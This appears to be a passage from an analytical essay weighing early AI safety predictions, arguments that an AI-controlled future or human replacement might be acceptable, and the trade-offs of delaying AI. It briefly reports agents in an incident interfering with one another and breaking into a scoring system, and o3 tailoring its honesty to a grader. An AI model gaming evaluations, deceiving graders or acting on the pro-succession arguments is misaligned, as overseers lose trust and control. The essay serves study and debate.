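After the July incident, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) asked how prescient the early AI safety writers had been. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess four documents from before 2015, including Yudkowsky's chapter, Omohundro's paper and Bostrom's book. According to his summary, Claude found that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were mostly right about "the shape of the problem" but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like. He also wrote that some of the drives Omohundro predicted have now appeared, although AI systems are not built as Omohundro expected.

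The review is weak evidence by itself. An AI model wrote the assessments, and Muehlhauser says he has not vetted them. He used to run MIRI, and he chose the documents just after an incident that resembled their predictions. The fourth document is a 2013 conversation that included Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, who now heads the company that makes Claude. Still, anyone can check the summary against the documents, and it matches them fairly well.

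Yudkowsky compared the old hope that neural networks would be intelligent to alchemy. All the leading AI systems are now neural networks, trained by a descendant of the method he mocked. But he also warned in the same chapter that researchers might build AI by piling up working algorithms, "with the researchers having no deep understanding of how the combined system ...", which is a good description of what happened.

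Omohundro expected self-improving systems to turn their goals into precise numerical scales and protect them from change. The agents in the July incident were much less orderly. They adopted goals from one another's messages without much suspicion and interfered with one another's work. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

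Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. Developers instead trained their models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models picked up human ideas about right and wrong from it. Forlini reports that in two of the published incidents, the model considered whether its actions were ethical and then carried on. These models understand ethics far better than the early writers expected, but they don't reliably act on that understanding.

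Yudkowsky also tended to assume that AI would make large, sudden jumps in ability. Progress has been fast, but it has come through many generations of models, and people have been able to study some failures in each. So far, the early view that there would be only one chance to get everything right looks too pessimistic. A sudden jump could still happen later, when AI does more of the work of improving AI.

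The AI safety case can be right about the mechanism even if its picture of the technology is wrong, just as Arrhenius was right that carbon dioxide warms the planet despite his crude model of the atmosphere. But he was lucky that his errors didn't spoil his conclusion, and we can't assume the same luck for AI. The general claims about AI systems cheating and escaping controls have held up better than the picture of a single-minded machine that pursues one fixed goal.

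### How bad would it be?

Killing everyone alive is wrong on almost every moral view. It would end billions of lives that people want to continue, violate everyone's rights and destroy nearly everything that anyone is working for. A few philosophers think life contains so much suffering that humanity should die out, but they generally mean that people should stop having children, not that anyone should be killed.

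People disagree more about how much worse extinction is than the deaths it would involve. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations matters will accept much larger sacrifices to prevent extinction than someone who counts only people now alive, though both will think it terrible. So if there is even a small risk that AI will kill everyone, safeguards that require little sacrifice are worthwhile on nearly any view. Only the case for more demanding safeguards depends on how much weight future generations get.

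Whether a peaceful loss of control would be bad is much more open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues say that even if the quality of life did not fall, losing control would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. A person who cares only about how well people live could reply that nothing of value would be lost. Most people already have almost no influence over the economy or the state, and many of them live happily.

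Part of this disagreement is about facts. People who can't correct a system have no protection if it later starts to treat them badly, so even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to want humans in control. But many people would object to losing control even if good treatment were guaranteed, much as they would object to living under a kind dictator whom nobody could remove. They value self-government for its own sake, and forecasts about living standards won't settle whether they should.

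The premise that misaligned AIs would do nothing valuable was easy to accept when the standard example was a machine that makes paperclips. It is less obvious for systems that have learned from human writing, and if AIs can have experiences, some philosophers would also count those experiences when judging the outcome's value. Yudkowsky himself raised an objection to the premise about delay in 2006, when he warned that people might neglect AI even though it could be their best protection against other catastrophes.

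A made-up example shows how much these judgments matter. Suppose that building advanced AI now has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and an 8 per cent chance of an outcome where everyone lives comfortably but humans permanently lose control. A delay would halve both risks. The table gives the losses on a scale where extinction is 100 if AIs' own lives have no moral value.

| View | Loss if everyone dies | Loss if humans only lose control | Expected loss without delay | Loss that delay avoids |
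|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control is nearly as bad as extinction | 100 | 80 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| The same, but the AIs' own lives make up for half of any loss | 50 | 40 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Losing control is a moderate loss | 100 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Losing control doesn't matter if people live well | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the delay means losing 2 units of benefits, it is worthwhile on the first two views but not on the others, although all four people agree on every probability. If the whole 10 per cent were a risk of everyone's death, the delay would avoid a loss of at least 2.5 units on every view, and all four would support it.

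The mechanism therefore affects how much the disputed values matter. Someone who mainly fears a violent takeover can rely on a judgment nearly everyone shares, but someone who mainly expects people to lose influence gradually has to persuade others that this would be terrible in itself. The exception is if the gradual loss ends in extinction, as Kulveit and colleagues think it could. If the benefits lost through delay were worth 6 units instead of 2, none of the four would support delay, even if the only danger were everyone's death.

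## Could a future controlled by AIs be less bad than the safety case says?

Some people largely accept that AIs will outdo humans and take control of the world, but deny that this would be very bad or that what the AIs did next would have little worth. If they are right, AI safety researchers resemble Kass as his opponents saw him, correctly foreseeing a strange future but mistaking its strangeness for harm.

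The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he compared humanity to ageing parents who fade away while their machine children seek their fortunes. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, also thinks of AIs as children. In a 2025 article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." But parents don't need the button, because no child can kill everyone and the police can stop a grown-up child who turns violent.

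Sutton gave a fuller argument in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. He said that nobody can call a halt because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. These are claims about mechanism, and someone who dreads AI could accept all of them. Sutton makes his value judgment separately, when he says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

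Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York, also in September 2025, on how to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would be content if humans died out, because AIs have learned from human writing and would carry on the human spirit. Vox calls this view highly influential. The attendees didn't necessarily share it, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool.

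### Descendants who disagree with us

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, has done the most to turn this attitude into an argument. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson (2023) assumes that human culture is very malleable, that it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now, so even without AI, people could live to see the world controlled by descendants whose values appal them. Hanson concludes that people who fear AI are mostly seeing the future clearly for the first time and disliking it, as most of their ancestors would have disliked the present.

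He also thinks that people have a reason to side with AIs. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls AIs "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" whatever in us shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and for the last ten thousand years most of that has been culture. Developers are giving AIs our culture, including humour, music and law, and AIs will pass it on to the AIs they build. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even odd ones. He therefore compares fear of AI to a ban on leaving Earth, imposed because people in space might outnumber those who stayed. Before anyone has left, the future space people are everyone's descendants, so it makes no sense to take sides against them.

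This argument defines descent by culture but relies on biology for its appeal. Even if AIs do count as descendants, the fact that natural selection favours something is not a reason to do it. Natural selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, yet few people give up contraception for that reason. The comparison with space also overlooks competition for resources. A settler on Mars doesn't need land on Earth, but AIs would start out on the same planet as people and use the same energy.

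In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both. If he is right, the extra fear is only prejudice against outsiders, so his argument depends almost entirely on that denial. He supports it by saying that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope.

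Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting, but he doesn't think it supports Hanson's conclusion. Hanson likes to ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we had not interfered. A more useful question is whether the Greeks would have approved of our values if they had understood everything, which is the same test that separated real approval of IVF from mere habit. With that understanding, Aristotle might have seen that slavery is wrong, and then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own values. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values. On his account, the Greeks would have stayed horrified, so their example is a reason to control the future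 more.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also disputes the history. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Mowshowitz says that an average ancient Greek would recover from the shock of our world and approve of much of it. Hanson lists what the Greek would hate, such as neglected gods, forgotten family lines, promiscuity and rudeness to elders. Mowshowitz answers that much ancient religion was a bargain, and that someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would stop on learning that it didn't work. Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy that ran on the values of China in 2000 BC, but not with a random rearrangement of its atoms. He thinks human values have stayed within tolerable bounds because people share a biology, which AIs don't, so the long record of human change is weak evidence about what AIs would want.

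### Would AIs want what we want?

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) expects AIs to be fairly human because their makers want them to fit into human jobs. He says companies and customers roughly choose AIs' values and keep testing them. He gives much less than a one per cent chance to the story in which an AI suddenly improves itself, changes its goals and conquers everyone, though he admits that this would be a poor outcome for humans. He is therefore calm partly because he rejects the usual mechanism, and he might change his verdict if a critic persuaded him that he was wrong about it.

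The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares training AIs to breeding dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and get rid of those that attack people, so most dogs are friendly. AI companies likewise retrain models that misbehave. But a breeder can select only on the behavior he sees. If dogs could tell when he was watching, he might end up with dogs that were gentle only when he was watching, much as the late version of o3 adjusted its honesty to whatever it predicted the grader would reward. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to do human jobs will have human values, since many employees do their jobs well without sharing their employer's values.

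Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we can't predict much from a mind's training about what it will want once it has new options. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly find something that satisfies the same drive without helping anyone.

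Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this argument "proves way too much". Selection and training also shape our human descendants, so we should expect them to turn murderous and joyless too, which nobody does. He also doubts that training reveals nothing about later wants. Falk Lieder, a reader of the essay, agrees with him about sucralose. Lieder argues that a creature with limited brainpower has to detect food by a few simple signs, so it was predictable that something other than food would one day trigger the detector. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, doubts that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries this way. Both could be right, because one can know that substitutes will appear without knowing which ones. A developer who wants to prevent them needs to know which ones.

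### How much can go missing?

Hanson's objection has more force if AIs would have to get nearly everything right, as Yudkowsky thinks they would. Since 2009 he has argued that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth", because losing one part of them can spoil the rest. If our successors kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, they might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in pleasant simulations. If they didn't care about consciousness, they might build a busy, impressive civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything.

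Whether value is this fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose ten things matter, and we score a future on each. We could average the ten scores, or we could multiply them, in which case a single zero makes the total zero.

| What the successors keep | Value if we take the average | Value if we multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Nine things in full, none of the tenth | 90% | 0% |
| 90% of each | 90% | 35% |
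| Half of each | 50% | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky's examples depend on at least a few of the ten good things combining by something like multiplication. This is plausible for consciousness, since most of the other good things seem to require someone to experience them, but less plausible for humour. Katja Grace has pointed out that the examples are rather special kinds of slight difference, so they don't show that every slight difference is ruinous.

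Another argument for the same conclusion is that two sets of values can agree about every ordinary case and still diverge when someone pursues them to the limit. Nearly all moral views approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But a being that could rearrange galaxies might fill them with bliss if it held one view and with hymns if it held another. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral views to train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map. A powerful AI whose values matched ours throughout training could likewise create a future we would hate.

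Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's argument applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily live in a simulation or repeat a perfect experience forever. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a future they controlled would be worthless to him, and they might find his nearly worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves after reading a persuasive book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and says it isn't Yudkowsky's view. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that makes paperclips. But if people can differ this much without ruining the future for one another, AIs may be able to differ from us somewhat too.

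So the fragility argument isn't enough to condemn all AIs in advance. It still matters how far a given AI's aims are from ours, and in which respects. It also matters how much power any one AI has, since slightly wrong aims do the most damage when nothing limits how far it can pursue them.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

A galaxy full of contented AIs sounds better than one full of machinery, but the two might look the same from outside. In the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Hanson suggests to Grace that developers could add conscious experience to AIs, perhaps cheaply, because customers would want it. Grace doubts it would be so easy, and thinks some customers would prefer a cook or a chauffeur who felt nothing. In his more recent essay *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson says there is almost no data on which physical systems are conscious.

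We know too little to be confidently pessimistic or confidently optimistic about a future controlled by AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett suspects that people assume misaligned AIs would not be conscious because they picture a machine that makes paperclips. An AI could pursue goals that nobody intended and still be conscious, perhaps more intensely than we are. Whether an AI feels anything is a separate question from whether it obeys us, so the safety case needs an extra argument to show that the lives of disobedient AIs would have little value.

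The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, warned against a similar confusion on the other side. An AI can deserve our sympathy and still be unfit to run the universe. If it controls a galaxy, it will fill the galaxy with what it wants, such as empty factories, and its own feelings may be a tiny part of the result, even if it is happy. Christiano thought that people who compare AIs to children could as reasonably compare them to companies, and picture an automated PepsiCo spreading from star to star in pursuit of something like profit. He also worried that companies would be able to design AIs to look lovable, and that anyone who doubted these AIs would seem cruel.

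Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would make good successors. An AI qualifies if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must therefore be worth at least 90 per cent as much as the AI that does what people want. One candidate was a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulated Earth and would be about as likely as we are to care about good things. For unaligned AIs in general, he tentatively guessed that their flourishing would make up for a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though he said that further thought could move this estimate to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

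Even so, he preferred to build an aligned AI. People who keep control can study the question for a thousand years and still hand over the universe if they decide they should, but they can't get it back if they hand it over first. This is probably the strongest reply to the successor view, because it works even if the view might be correct.

### Where the facts run out

Whether an AI is conscious and what it wants are questions of fact, though nobody yet knows how to answer them. Deciding whether its wants are similar enough to ours also takes some judgment. Hanson imagines someone who doesn't mind a favourite song being forgotten if people still like hip hop, hip hop disappearing if there is still music, or music disappearing if there is still something skilful and difficult to enjoy. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. But knowing what the AIs actually want would still end many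 arguments, since hardly anyone would consider a desire for paperclips similar enough to ours.

The next table shows how much the facts could settle for a person who values happy lives of any kind and for one who wants human ways of life to continue. In both cases, AIs take over without harming anyone alive.

| What the AIs turn out to be | Values happy lives of any kind | Wants human ways of life to continue |
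|---|---|---|
| Conscious and happy, with aims like ours | Good | Mostly good |
| Conscious and happy, with alien aims | Good if there are many of them | Bad |
| Not conscious, with aims like ours | Good if they create happy beings | Good if they preserve people or beings like them |
| Not conscious, with alien aims | Worthless | Bad |

The two people clearly disagree only about AIs that are happy but have alien aims. Learning more about the AIs won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether a future can be good when it contains little that we care about.

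*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives the most careful argument that a future controlled by AIs could be less bad than the safety case says. Most people agree that we shouldn't damage the future for a small gain to ourselves. Shiller's example is that it would be wrong to keep causing global warming for profit, even though a different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so the victims of warming would not otherwise have existed. He then argues that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, we should make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice. He sees no principled line between the two, because if we don't know who will exist, we can't harm or help particular people and can only choose a better or worse set of lives.

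He also assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally important feature of natural minds, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, disease and ageing. He concludes that once artificial lives can be much better than ours and make better use of resources, we should let humanity die out and give the planet to them.

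Suppose a human life has a value of 50 and uses ten units of resources, while an artificial life has a value of 90 and uses one. A thousand units then support 100 people with a total value of 5,000, or 1,000 artificial beings with a total value of 90,000. Most of that gain comes from supporting more beings, not from making each one happier. Someone who wants to make lives better but sees no merit in making more of them will be much less impressed.

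Shiller answers the obvious objections. If some hardship makes a life better, designers can include the right amount. Medicine might perfect human beings instead, but he thinks it is probably easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that wasn't designed to be repaired. If humans add to the world's variety, we could keep a few small human communities. He also concedes that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may take the article as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

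Those assumptions limit how far his article can help the other advocates of AI successors. His artificial beings are wise and kind because people have learned to make them so, a skill that AI safety researchers say nobody has. A misaligned AI is not the successor he describes, so someone who accepts his whole argument has a strong reason to want AI development to wait until developers can choose what they create.

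Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, rejects the idea that humanity should step aside for something more valuable. She says that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Shiller could reply that the future would be valuable to the AIs. But if nothing is valuable except from somebody's point of view, people have no reason to adopt the AIs' point of view before the AIs exist. Shiller's conclusion needs some standard that applies to everyone, and those who deny that there is one can refuse to step aside without making any mistake. (They can also choose to have artificial heirs for their own reasons. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because something like us would carry on after we die.)

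### People who are already alive

A gradual change in values, however large, doesn't kill anyone. A reader of *AI fear is mostly fear of future* complained that Hanson compares changing human cultures with an AI takeover and barely mentions that in the takeover "all humans die". So Mowshowitz can be relaxed about a galaxy with ancient Chinese values and still dread AI, which he thinks is very likely to destroy everything of value. The point holds whoever is right about the Greeks, and whether or not the AIs would write good music after killing us.

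The more careful advocates of AI successors accept this. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and wants humanity to end by having fewer children, or none, with artificial company for the last generation. Hanson hopes people will retire on their investments, but admits this is "far from assured" in a world that changes as much in a decade as ours would in a thousand years. He expects wages to fall to what it costs to run an AI, well below what a human needs to live, and urges people to insure against losing their jobs. Even a peaceful succession could therefore kill people who own little and have no insurance.

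A reply to Carlsmith's essay gives a reason to expect less violence. Clever people could band together to overpower everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs may also have rival interests, and any AI that recruits others to a plot risks exposure. The agents in the Hugging Face incident both cooperated and got in one another's way. But rivalry among the powerful has often harmed bystanders, and another reader answers that rivalry among AIs may make little difference to us unless many of them are reliably on our side.

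If everyone survives and lives well, the remaining loss is control over the future. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that humanity has ever had it. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and new diseases would follow. Farming spread because groups that farmed outgrew groups that didn't. He says no generation really chooses its future as long as competition or chance drives events.

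Garfinkel still sees reasons for concern, but he replaces the vague worry with more specific ones. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take charge of its future for the first time. All three could happen even if every AI did what its user asked, just as an early plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed because of politics, not engineering. Having less choice is also different from getting a worse result, and he later added that AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by those of hunter-gatherers, since AIs need not share the biases that human biology gives us.

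Hanson and Garfinkel agree that humanity might soon be able to control its future, but disagree about whether it would use that power well. Garfinkel describes this coordination as an opportunity. Hanson fears it because he thinks that people who could see the future coming would vote to stop it, and that humanity would then stay in the solar system and slowly decay.

### What survival secures

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, some written with Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to doubt that human control guarantees a good future. MacAskill calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying S, the chance that we avoid a near-total catastrophe, by F, how good the future will be if we do, measured against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. His own views are close to 80 per cent for S and 10 per cent for F, which gives an expected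 value of 8 per cent of that best future.

| | Survival (S) | Quality if we survive (F) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival made certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Quality slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Quality perfected | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing every risk of catastrophe adds 2 points, and perfecting the future adds 72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent does as much good as making survival certain. MacAskill admits that improving the future may be harder than protecting it, and says only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

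A score of 10 per cent need not describe a bad world. He thinks the future could be wonderful by our standards and still fall far short of what is possible. One reason is that value may behave like the multiplied scores in the earlier table. A single major moral mistake that nobody recognises at the time would then remove most of it.

How bad it would be to lose control to AIs depends on how good a human future would be. If a human future would score 10 and an AI future 5, losing control loses 5 points. If the human future would score 80, it loses 75. So people who expect little from humanity should be less troubled by AI successors, as long as nobody gets killed. MacAskill puts a takeover by misaligned AI among the futures worth roughly nothing. But according to a footnote to one of the essays, a society run by AIs could be nearly ideal if they found the right moral view and acted on it.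 The low score for humans also strengthens Christiano's case for waiting, because there is more to gain from working out what a good future would be before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

### Is it more like IVF or more like warming?

Advocates of AI successors would like their critics to change their minds, as people who once found it repugnant to begin a child's life in a dish did after meeting children born through IVF. By the advocates' analogy, perhaps it doesn't matter if a child is made of silicon either. Shiller even relies on a principle that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed for choosing among embryos, which says that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life.

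But IVF adds a child to a family without removing anyone. Everyone knew in 1978 that a healthy baby would be conscious and would grow up with human wants, whereas nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious or want what humans want. Couples who disliked IVF could refuse it, but nobody could opt out of a world run by AIs. The adults whose approval vindicated IVF had also mostly been alive before it existed. If humanity dies out, only the AIs will be left to approve, and their approval will count for as little as that of Russell's obedient workers.

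The comparison with warming is less favorable to the successor view. Arrhenius compared two climates and overlooked the harm of moving between them. Hanson comes close to the same mistake when he says he isn't sure why he should care about "clock time" rather than how many events the important creatures experience. But human lives won't speed up with AI, just as trees and towns don't speed up when the climate changes faster. A sixty-year-old who loses a livelihood in one year has only that year to adapt, even if AIs experience a thousand years' worth of events in it. And a world arranged for AIs might suit them as well as the Tertiary climate suited the creatures that had evolved in it, without suiting us.

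Warming, however, doesn't create a new kind of being whose happiness might outweigh the losses, so Sen, Nussbaum and the Pope can all condemn it simply for taking away food and homes. AIs could eventually far outnumber all the people who have ever lived. If they can be happy, a verdict that left them out would repeat the planner's mistake of counting only the effects inside the town boundary.

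## Could slowing AI or hurrying it be the misjudged choice?

People who want to slow AI down and people who want to hurry it mostly agree that it will be extremely powerful. Either group could be right about that and still choose badly. Slowing AI down gives people more time to prevent a catastrophe, but it also postpones cures. Which choice is the mistake depends on how large these effects are and whose lives count.

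### Everyone who could ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from a seemingly overwhelming argument that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should favour haste. The stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. By his most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the galaxies around us loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives.

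Bostrom concluded that such a person should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

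This exchange rate depends on giving full weight to people who don't exist yet. In the same paper, Bostrom considered someone who cares only about people who are alive or will exist anyway. That person has to balance safety against speed, because people may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### People now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it they would have about 1,400, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that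 AI kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. The limit is so high partly because the formula compares building superintelligence at once with never building it, whereas many people who want a delay don't want it to last for ever. The limit also depends on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

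Bostrom then asks how long to wait, assuming that safety research steadily lowers the risk. He finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if it is very slow, and the risk soon becomes small enough to accept if it is very fast. He thinks a pause is most useful after developers have a capable enough system but before they release it widely, because they can then test the system itself. He also notes that someone who is old or ill has reason to want superintelligence sooner than a healthy young person does.

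*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not claim to settle the matter. The preface to its online version says that the paper leaves out the view that counts future generations, and that the best timing overall also depends on other factors.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

A simpler calculation shows what matters most. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and only living people count, a one-year delay costs 62 million lives. Extinction costs 8.2 billion. The delay therefore saves lives on average if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

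62 million / 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points

To justify a year's delay, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would need to believe that the extra year of work removes about a thirteenth of it. At a risk of 1 per cent, the extra work would have to remove three-quarters of it, and below 0.76 per cent no delay could be justified. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

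| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 0.08 |
| AI prevents early deaths but not ageing, so a death during the delay loses 15 years and extinction loses 40 per person | 0.28 |
| Everyone has 40 years left after AI arrives, and AI makes life twice as good | 2.0 |
| The year of waiting adds a 0.1% risk of extinction from war or disease | 0.86 |
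| A hundred future people count for each living person | 0.0075 |
| All future lives count, at Bostrom's 2003 rate | 0.0000001 |

The disputed facts in the table move the threshold between 0.08 and 2 points. Counting future people moves it by a factor of millions, so the same delay can be right under values that count them and a weighting error under values that don't. Someone who counts only living people may still support a delay if they think it would make AI much safer.

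Supporters of delay often argue that it can be reversed, unlike extinction, but ending a delay would not bring back the people who died during it.

Bostrom's model probably makes waiting look worse than it is. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.76 per cent, which is low because so many people are young. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of what is left. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, waiting a year gains nothing, because the two points of risk it removes only make up for the deaths. If the death rate stayed at 0.76 per cent, the best wait would be about ten years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 7 per cent. The expected share of people now alive who survive would then be about 86 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if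 AI arrived at once. The present population's death rate would rise as it aged, so the best wait is a little shorter.

Medicine could also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer delay. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. But a pause in training stronger models would not stop doctors from using existing ones.

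### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

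The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

At 170,000 deaths a day, two to three days would mean at most about half a million deaths. To make up for those deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.006 percentage points, or one chance in 16,000, and it would give Anthropic's security and alignment teams six more weeks. The delay seems worthwhile if those weeks make the model meaningfully safer, but nobody outside the company can easily tell whether they will.

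Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

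Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take and whether a rival would stop, which are questions of fact. If Amodei is right about rivals, a pause in one country could stop AI research there, as its supporters intend, and still make the world less safe.

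### Did the warnings start the race?

Early warnings about AI may have sped up its development. Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he had begun working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondered whether to stay in the field. He decided that how risky AI is depends on how people build it, so he helped found Anthropic to show that developers could be careful and to press other companies to do the same. The plan works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

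OpenAI has a similar history. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up advanced AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky had spent years warning against such work, but the claim fits what Altman wrote in 2015.

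The physicist Leo Szilard had a similar experience in 1939, when he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, while the German programme never came close to building one. People who are warned that somebody dangerous may build something first also hear that it can be built and is worth having.

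The effect of the AI warnings is hard to judge because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Google and Facebook were already investing heavily in neural networks by 2014. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the design behind today's language models while working on translation. A race to build AI would probably have happened anyway, perhaps a few years later and with fewer people involved who worried about the risks.

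Founders also have a motive to describe their companies as a response to danger, much as Gatling had a motive to describe his gun as a way to save soldiers. Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. His admission about acceleration doesn't help the company, so it is more credible than his claim to have reduced the risk overall.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They said that any company or country that slowed down first would risk falling behind its rivals.

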